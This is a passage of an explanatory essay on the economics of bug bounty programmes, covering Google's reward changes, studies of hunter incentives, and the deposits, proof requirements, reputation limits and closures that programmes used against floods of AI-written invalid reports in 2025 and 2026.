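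Hunters also seem to have moved between cells. The share of flaws in Tier 2, which covers ordinary Google applications, fell from about 29% to about 14%. That implies a drop from roughly ten a month to seven, even though Google had raised the Tier 2 rewards too. Incentive compatibility predicts such a shift because hunters compare the rewards for different cells, and the gap between sensitive and ordinary applications for remote code execution had grown from nothing to $26,010. Some of the shift may come from labelling, because Google redrew the table's columns when it raised the rewards.

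Other events in the same six months make the results harder to interpret. In October 2024 Google moved flaws in its Cloud products to a separate programme with similar rewards. The researchers kept these flaws in their main analysis. When they removed them, the overall rise disappeared, but hunters still reported more high-value flaws than before. In December Google offered a large grant to a small group of top hunters, which drew them away from ordinary reports. Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* records that Google also restructured Chrome's rewards on 28 August 2024 to encourage deeper research. If the grant and the Chrome rewards had any influence, they would tend to hide part of the effect of the July change.

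The researchers also examined the gap between the main programme and the other two, then repeated this as if one of the others had raised its rewards. The gap grew only for the programme that had actually raised its rewards. With just three programmes, this is a visual check, not a formal test. The total number of flaws kept growing into 2025, but Tier 0 and high-merit flaws tapered off later that year, perhaps because hunters had already found the more accessible ones.

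### Who found the extra flaws

The number of new hunters arriving each month stayed about the same after July 2024, but more of the newcomers were highly productive in their first six months. A group of people, rather than one outlier, accounted for the difference. None of the most productive newcomers had moved over from the other Google programmes in the study, though a few of those who found Tier 0 or high-merit flaws had.

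Returning hunters also found more Tier 0 and high-merit flaws than they used to, although their share of all flaws hardly changed. This suggests that some of them could have found such flaws earlier but had not thought it worth the effort.

The researchers explain the pattern with two kinds of hunter, much like the experts and non-experts in the race model. Professional hunters treat the work as a major source of income and go where the pay is good. Incidental hunters come across a flaw while using a Google product, or search as a hobby. They need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but a higher reward makes little difference to them. Most participants appear to be incidental, which would explain why much higher rewards did not bring in more people.

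This explanation is plausible, but the data cannot show whether the productive newcomers were more skilled than earlier ones or only worked harder because the rewards were higher. Some may have moved from other companies' programmes, in which case those companies lost some of the work that Google gained.

### Older estimates from HackerOne

Sridhar and Ng found a much weaker response to money. From more than 3,800 monthly observations of HackerOne programmes between August 2014 and January 2020, covering over 50,000 valid reports, they estimated an elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2 for the median programme. In their regressions, doubling the bounty brings in about half a report more each month, compared with the four reports the median programme receives.

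Sridhar and Ng's results disagree less with Google's than they appear to. Google's elasticity for all flaws, 0.21, is close to theirs, and its large values come only from the most valuable flaws. Sridhar and Ng had no measure of severity, so they counted a trivial flaw as much as a critical one, and they say their estimate is probably too low for this reason. The typical bounty in their data was also only about $367, which is unlikely to persuade a professional to spend months looking for a flaw. HackerOne's programme managers told them that beginners care least about price and the best hackers care most.

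Their statistical method does not fully solve the problem either. It corrects for reverse causation in the number of new programmes and the time a company takes to fix flaws, but not in the bounty itself. This matters because a company may pay more when its flaws are harder to find.

Sridhar and Ng also found that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in the reference group, and retailers about 1.4 fewer. They connect this with an argument by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, that hackers weigh a bounty against what a flaw could earn them elsewhere. Criminals can easily turn stolen bank accounts into money. But banks may simply have better defences, and the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

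*Hackers' Self-Selection in Crowdsourced Bug Bounty Programs* studies how much a programme tells hunters about its rewards and scope, not how much it pays. The data cover 156 public HackerOne programmes from January 2015 to February 2019. Arrah-Marie Jo measured the length of each programme's policy and whether it set out rewards and scope in detail, and judged hunters by HackerOne's scores of their past work. More detailed policies drew more hunters, but the hunters' quality was lower on average and varied more.

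One explanation is that a vague policy puts off people who doubt that they will earn anything, while hunters with a strong record trust their own judgement. A vague table might then screen hunters without a menu, though it would also attract fewer of them. Google instead made its table more detailed, with three rows for some kinds of flaw that had shared one, yet the number of newcomers stayed flat and the best of them were better. The higher rewards probably mattered more than the extra detail, but Google changed both at once.

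### What the payments say about costs

None of these studies measures hunters' search costs, so none can test IR, IC or minimal pay directly. But the averages imply that Google's monthly bill for the flaws in the study rose from about $53,000 to about $202,000. If the higher rewards caused the whole increase in flaws, each additional flaw cost Google about $11,500. That is more than the average reward of $4,175 because Google also paid more for flaws that hunters would have reported anyway.

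In the theory, that extra payment would be rent, but in practice some of it paid for harder work or more valuable flaws. Nobody can say how much without knowing the hunters' costs.

The number of newcomers stayed flat, which suggests that the IR condition was already slack for incidental hunters. The old rewards covered the effort of writing a report, and higher ones could not make people find more flaws by chance. However, the data do not cover hunters who considered the programme and stayed away, for whom IR fails.

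The move out of Tier 2 is consistent with hunters comparing rewards across the table, as incentive compatibility (IC) assumes. Testing IC itself would require knowing each hunter's potential earnings and chance of success in every other cell.

It is even harder to tell from a rise whether a reward is the lowest that would work. More Tier 0 reports after the rise suggest that the old reward was too low for some hunters, but $75,000 might have worked as well as $101,010. A cut is more informative, because if Google lowered a reward and the same hunters still reported the same flaws, the old reward must have been higher than necessary.

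### The new prices of 2026

Google made such cuts in 2026. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (early May 2026) describes a surge of reports produced with AI tools, many of poor quality, and a shift in Google's rewards towards quality and real-world impact.

SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that Chrome's base reward for memory-safety flaws is now $500, with multipliers for flaws that attackers could more easily reach or exploit. Security researchers pointed out that some rewards were a tenth of what they had been. Google also phased out bonuses introduced the year before. It wants short reports with proof that a bug exists, because AI can now write long explanations without effort and Google's own tools can explain bugs and suggest fixes. The maximum reward for a full chain of exploits against Chrome is still $250,000.

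Google raised its top Android rewards. It now pays up to $1.5 million, up from $1 million, for an attack on the security chip in its Pixel phones that needs no action by the victim and survives a restart. If the attack does not survive a restart, the maximum is $750,000, up from $500,000. According to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M*, the revised programme targets kinds of flaw that automated tools struggle to detect. The announcement quoted in Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* says that some Android rewards would fall too, so Google did not simply move money from Chrome to Android.

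The running example shows why a tool that makes easy work cheaper can upset a whole table. The tasks have difficulty 10, 6 and 2 and pay 18, 14 and 6, in thousands of dollars. Suppose an AI tool lowers the cost of the easiest task to 1 for every hunter and changes nothing else. At the old rewards, hunter 2 now makes 5 from the easiest task and only 2 from the middle one, and switches. The principal can respond in two ways:

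| Response | Rewards for difficulty 10, 6 and 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the easy reward to its new cost | 16, 12, 1 | 29 |
| Leave the easy reward and raise the others | 21, 17, 6 | 44 |

Either response restores incentive compatibility, but the cut is much cheaper. Google did roughly this with Chrome, lowering the ordinary rewards and keeping the top one. A fall in the cost of easy work does not by itself explain why Google raised the top Android rewards, because in the example it also lowers the cheapest rewards for the harder tasks. Google may now put a higher value on flaws that its own tools miss, or it may be worried about what others would pay for them.

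Google expects its total payments to rise in 2026 even though many single rewards are lower. TechRadar's *Google will now pay up to $1.5 million* reports that it paid $17.1 million to 747 researchers in 2025, over 40% more than the year before. The cuts are therefore a poor test of the smallest reward hunters will accept. If hunters keep sending Chrome flaws at a tenth of the old reward, the old reward may have been too high, or the AI tools may have made the flaws easier to find.

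OpenAI has raised its rewards twice. In March 2025 it lifted the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000, which it described as a commitment to rewarding meaningful findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. In November 2026 it raised the possible total to $172,000 with bonuses, but the highest base reward is still $100,000, for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The bigger change was lower down the table, where the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. In *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient*, a title taken from OpenAI's explanation, Hale (2026) links the rise to growing worry about AI attacks.

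Two of the bonuses depend on more than the flaw itself. High-quality reports earn a multiplier on the base reward, since a reliable demonstration of a flaw helps engineers fix it. A five-tier loyalty programme pays larger bonuses to hunters in higher tiers, so two people who report equally serious flaws may now receive different amounts. Hunters also have less reason to hide their skill for fear of lower offers later, because a good record raises their future pay.

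OpenAI also applied the new ranges to reports still awaiting a decision, and promised to pay the difference on bounties awarded in the previous 30 days if the new ranges would have paid more. This money came too late to encourage the searches it rewards, but it may still be well spent if it convinces hunters that they lose nothing by reporting a flaw at once instead of waiting for the next rise.

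## Keeping out worthless reports

So far, the principal has had to satisfy individual rationality so that good hunters find the work worthwhile. A public bug bounty also needs this condition to fail for people with nothing to report. They can paste in a scanner's output or ask a chatbot for a flaw, and if that takes a minute, even a small chance of payment makes it worthwhile. The programme still has to review what they submit.

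### What a deposit does

Suppose a valid report pays $500 and writing any report costs $1 in effort. Half of a strong hunter's reports are valid, compared with 2% of a weak hunter's. The strong hunter expects to earn 0.5 × 500 − 1 = $249 from each report. The weak hunter expects to earn 0.02 × 500 − 1 = $9, and so will send as many as possible.

The programme loses far more than the weak sender gains. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a free tool for transferring data, wrote in a July 2025 blog post that each report occupies three or four people for between half an hour and three hours each. Even at the lowest of these figures, 50 reports from the weak sender would take 75 person-hours to review and yield one real flaw.

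Now suppose the programme asks for a deposit D with each report, returns it if the report is valid and keeps it otherwise. A sender whose reports are valid with probability p, and who spends w on writing one, expects

p b − w − (1 − p) D,

where b is the bounty. For the weak sender this is 9 − 0.98D, which is negative once D exceeds about $9.18. The table compares a $10 deposit with some alternatives:

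| Terms | Strong hunter's expected gain per report | Weak sender's expected gain per report |
|---|---|---|
| $500 bounty | $249 | $9 |
| $500 bounty, $10 deposit | $244 | −$0.80 |
| $510 bounty, $10 deposit | $249 | −$0.60 |
| $500 bounty, $10 fee with no refund | $239 | −$1 |
| $49 bounty | $23.50 | −$0.02 |

A lower bounty is a poor way to separate the two. Each dollar off the bounty costs the strong hunter 50 cents per report on average and the weak sender 2 cents, so the programme has to cut it below $50 before the weak sender gives up. A strong hunter who spends $100 worth of time searching for each report would leave once it fell below $200. Each dollar of deposit, by contrast, costs the strong hunter 50 cents and the weak sender 98 cents. Raising the bounty to $510 returns the $5 that the deposit costs the strong hunter on average, and the programme's average net payment for that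 hunter's reports is then the same as without a deposit.

Rearranging the formula shows that a sender gains only if p is above (w + D)/(b + D). With a $500 bounty, this cut-off is 0.2% without a deposit, 2.2% with a $10 deposit and 16.8% with a $100 deposit. The deposit has to grow with the bounty. If the bounty is $10,000, a $10 deposit stops only senders whose reports are valid less than about 0.11% of the time, and stopping the 2% sender takes a deposit of more than $203. People who send worthless reports tend to seek large bounties. According to LWN, a Linux news site, Stenberg said in a talk that every report arrives labelled critical.

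A deposit deters careless senders, but it also deters an honest sender who has seen something odd and thinks there is a 2% chance it is a flaw. The programme may want that report if the flaw could be serious.

### Paying hunters to check their work

The example uses fixed validity rates, but hunters can raise theirs by checking findings before submitting them. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) modelled this choice before chatbots could write reports. Invalid reports were already common. Bugcrowd had marked 34.5% of submissions to its public programmes as invalid, and HackerOne had marked 54% invalid before new rules cut its share to about 25%.

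In the model, a hacker who searches for time t finds D(t) possible flaws, of which a share Φ are real. The hacker can then spend time v checking I(v) of them and drop the false ones. Everything else goes to the programme, which receives ΦD(t) valid reports and (1 − Φ)(D(t) − I(v)) invalid ones. The hacker's payoff is

bΦD(t) − W(t + v),

where W is the value of the hacker's time. Checking appears here only as a cost, since it never adds a valid report. So hackers never check, whatever the bounty, and a higher bounty brings in more valid and more invalid reports in the same proportion.

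Laszka and colleagues compare three remedies. A programme can accept reports only from hackers whose share of valid reports is above a minimum. It can limit how many reports each hacker can send. Or it can deduct a set amount from a hacker's pay for each invalid report, which they call a validation reward.

In their numerical example, a valid report is worth 10 to the programme, processing any report costs 1, and one finding in five is real. Without any rule, the best bounty is 2.07. The rules raise the programme's payoff as follows:

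| Rule | Gain if all hackers check equally well | Gain if some check much more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum accuracy | 70% | 31% |
| Limit on number of reports | 55% | 13% |
| Deduction for invalid reports | 69% | 52% |

The first column keeps the bounty at 2.07, and the second uses the programme's best bounty for each rule. Under the paper's functions, equally skilled hackers start checking once the deduction exceeds 3% of the bounty, and check everything once it reaches about 8%. Valid reports then fall by about 29%, because each one takes more of a hacker's time, but invalid reports disappear.

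A minimum accuracy has to be the same for everyone, so it is too strict for slow checkers or too lenient for fast ones. With a deduction, each hacker checks until one more check takes more time than it saves. The limit on reports did worst and was the easiest to get wrong, since a limit set slightly too low cut off valid reports. If the bounty is too low, any of the rules can drive hackers away. The percentages depend on functions that Laszka and colleagues picked, but they report that other reasonable numbers gave the same pattern.

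Deducting money for each invalid report gives the same incentive as a forfeited deposit, but a programme can deduct only from someone it owes money. Most of the weak sender's reports earn nothing, and a sender who builds up a debt can open a new account. A deposit avoids this because the programme holds the money first. Laszka and colleagues thought an earlier proposal to charge testers for processing their reports would keep too many people out, but some programmes now do something very close to it.

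### What AI changed

Writing a plausible report used to take work, which helped deter worthless reports, as a deposit does. If the weak sender in the example had needed $50 worth of time to write each report, they would have stood to lose $40 on each one and would not have sent any.

The curl project's bounty programme received 477 reports in its first five and a half years, of which 15.4% described real vulnerabilities and 65.3% were not even bugs. Stenberg did not consider this much of a problem, because the worst reports took only a few minutes to dismiss. In 2025 the share of real vulnerabilities fell below 5%, and by July about a fifth of all submissions were what he calls AI slop. A long, well-written report about a flaw that doesn't exist takes much longer to disprove than an obviously bad one, so AI made worthless reports slower to review as well as quicker to write.

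Past awards averaged $1,220. At that rate, a sender with one valid report in a hundred can expect to earn about $12 per report, enough to make sending them worthwhile if a chatbot writes them.

Other programmes describe the same problem. In May 2026 GitHub, which hosts software projects, reported a sharp increase in submissions that had no working demonstration or described theoretical attacks that failed under scrutiny. It attributed the growth in reports partly to AI tools, but welcomes their use if a person has validated the result. Bugcrowd cited a 334% rise in its queue over three weeks. These are the programmes' own accounts, and they can't always tell which reports AI wrote. Stenberg said curl had also received more "human slop", some of which he suspected was produced with help from AI.

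### Deposits, fees and proof

Cantina, a platform for bounties on blockchain software, lets programmes require a deposit, and its rules give $10 and $100 as examples. Hunters get the deposit back if the finding is valid or if Cantina rejects it for an ordinary reason, such as being out of scope. They lose it only for low-effort or AI-generated reports. Honest hunters lose less under this rule than under the deposit in the example, but the rule deters others less. If reviewers recognise only half of the weak sender's invalid reports as low-effort, the deposit has to exceed $18.37 instead of $9.18. The rule also gives whoever keeps the forfeited deposits a reason to judge harshly.

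The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, avoids that conflict by making reporters destroy a small amount of cryptocurrency before they can submit. Nobody receives the money, so nobody gains from rejecting a report. But the payment is never refunded, so a hunter who reports a real flaw pays as much as one who submits a worthless report.

The Foundation also requires a proof of concept, a working demonstration of the flaw. For most targets, this must run on a local copy of an Ethereum network or as a test that others can repeat. The Foundation instructs AI agents to reproduce a flaw before confirming it. GitHub has required a working proof of concept since May 2026, and now gives merchandise instead of money for reports that lead to a fix but show no significant security risk.

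Requiring proof works well to separate senders who have found real flaws from those who haven't, because demonstrating a real flaw is much easier than convincingly faking one. The requirement can also keep out good reports. Oyama and colleagues describe a case in which the security firm GitGuardian reported leaked private keys and received no bounty, because reviewers wanted proof that would have required an actual attack.

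### Track records and limits

HackerOne gives each hunter a score, called signal, based on the outcomes of past reports, and programmes can restrict or block people with low scores. The Node.js project, which makes software for running web applications, stopped accepting reports from newcomers with no signal. Code4rena uses a similar score to limit how many reports a hunter may send, and Immunefi allows new accounts one report every 24 hours until they have earned a payment. Since 2023, Sherlock has withheld payouts from hunters whose valid reports are too few or too small a share of their total, so a lucky find alone earns nothing.

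GitHub lets newcomers without enough signal send up to four reports. In the $500 example, those reports are worth 4 × $9 = $36 to the weak sender, so the rule works only if opening a new account takes more than $36 in money and effort. Stenberg found that it takes almost none. Bans and reputation penalties did little at curl because a banned user could return under another name the next day.

On 27 July 2026 GitHub also split its programme into a public track and an invitation-only one:

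| Severity | Public track | Invitation-only track |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

To qualify for the higher rates, a hunter needs one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings. Of the rules described here, this one is closest to a menu that sorts hunters by skill, but hunters can't choose the better contract without qualifying. The required record acts like a skills test that stops weaker hunters from posing as stronger ones. The lower public rates also make worthless reports less profitable.

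The split may create a new incentive to delay reporting serious flaws. If GitHub pays qualifying reports at the public rate, a newcomer who reports a critical flaw at once gets $10,000. By first reporting seven minor flaws, the same person would qualify and could then get at least $30,000 for the critical one. The risk that someone else reports the flaw first reduces this incentive, as does GitHub's option to award bonuses, but a hunter who expects no rivals still has reason to delay reporting the worst flaw.

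In June 2026, Apple limited how many reports each researcher can have open at once, but it has not published the number (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*). Researchers who reach the limit reportedly have to wait 30 days. The limit applies regardless of accuracy, and a researcher with a real flaw to report soon reached it.

A start-up called Bynario used ChatGPT to find more than 50 flaws in macOS in three weeks. According to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026), one exploit could give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac, but Bynario could not submit it because it had already sent five reports that year. Apple began reviewing the findings after the *Financial Times* took up the story. According to 9to5Mac, Apple told the newspaper that researchers can easily ask for a higher limit. Researchers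 with a serious flaw are more likely to ask, which may reduce the harm the limit does, but AI has also made it normal for one small team to have dozens of real flaws to report.

### Closing the programme

Some programmes stopped paying for reports altogether. Curl ended its bounty on 31 January 2026, having paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019. Stenberg explains in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the aim was to remove the incentive to submit made-up flaws. He had already tried a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports.

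He also rejected an entry fee. Charging people in many countries means handling disputes and refunds, and a volunteer project has less capacity for this than a commercial platform. A fee would also keep out some people who had found real problems.

In April 2026 Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* reported that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025, nearly all showed signs of AI, and 15–16% described real vulnerabilities, the same share as before the flood of slop. This fits the idea that money had attracted the weak senders. But AI tools were improving over the same months, and people from many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him that they saw the same trend. The data can't separate the two causes. They show that AI-written reports need not be worthless, and that a project that pays for no reports can still receive more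 good ones than it can comfortably handle.

The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, also paused new reports, according to SecurityWeek. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme, which had paid between $100 and $31,337. Google blamed automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google had warned in March about AI-generated reports of bugs that did not exist (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

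The freeze does not cover reports of attacks on the software supply chain, such as tampering with code a project depends on, or reports Google had already received. Google plans to redesign the programme and give an update in early 2027 (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*).

In the meantime, Google suggests its other programmes or the Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to the code. A patch is easier to screen than a report. Stenberg notes that curl runs about 200 automatic checks on each proposed change, and no one needs to look at it until it passes.

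### When barriers drive away experts

Rules against worthless reports also take good hunters' time or money, and some may leave. In Oyama and colleagues' model of the race between hunters and attackers, the experts' cost of taking part represents deposits, proofs and similar rules. The vendor also bears a triage burden β, the cost of processing reports per unit of the experts' total search effort. Attackers never use the platform, so they don't have to follow these rules.

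In the main example, tighter rules cut the number of experts from 25.8 to 8.8 at an unchanged bounty. Attackers then find more flaws first, but the vendor pays fewer bounties and reviews fewer reports. With no triage burden, the vendor's total cost rises from 13.1 to 14.3 in the model's units. At a burden of 0.4, it falls from 16.8 to 15.7. The rules lower the vendor's total cost only when the burden exceeds about 0.211.

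The threshold rises with the damage from a breach, from about 0.12 if a breach costs 10 to 0.21 if it costs 30 and 0.85 if it costs 100, so tighter rules are riskiest for vendors with the most to lose. The threshold falls if attackers gain less from a flaw than the main example assumes. Nobody has measured β for a real programme, and it doesn't translate directly into dollars per report, so a particular vendor can't use the figure of 0.211 to decide what to do.

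In the main example, a vendor that resets its bounty after the rules change never gains from the change. At a burden of 0.2, it raises the bounty from 17.3 to 19.7 and keeps about 6 experts instead of 15, but its cost still rises from 14.6 to 15.0. If it wanted fewer experts, it could have saved money by cutting the bounty instead. At burdens above about 0.30, its best bounty attracts nobody, so the rules make no difference.

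A platform could easily miss the harm, because each remaining expert's chance of winning a race rises from 1.7% to 2.3%, and the average hunter on the platform appears to be doing better.

Every report in the model comes from an expert's search and none is worthless, so a rule can reduce the review bill only by making experts search less in total. Oyama and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the benefit the rules were meant to bring. The omission probably also explains why the vendor that resets its bounty never gains from a rule. Cutting the bounty is a good substitute for an entry rule when everyone who reports is equally skilled. But in the $500 example, a cut deep enough to deter the weak sender costs the strong hunter $225.50 a report, while a deposit that deters the same sender costs the hunter $5. With enough weak senders, even a vendor that constantly adjusts its bounty could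 gain from a rule.

Oyama and colleagues also offer a test that a vendor can apply without knowing β. A rule has helped if it saves more on reviews and bounties than the cost of a breach multiplied by the drop in valid severe reports. Suppose a breach would cost $150,000 and a new deposit is followed by two fewer valid severe reports a year. The deposit has certainly paid off if it saves more than $300,000 a year, because the two unreported flaws can have led to at most two breaches. If it saves less, it may still have paid off, since attackers might never have found either flaw.
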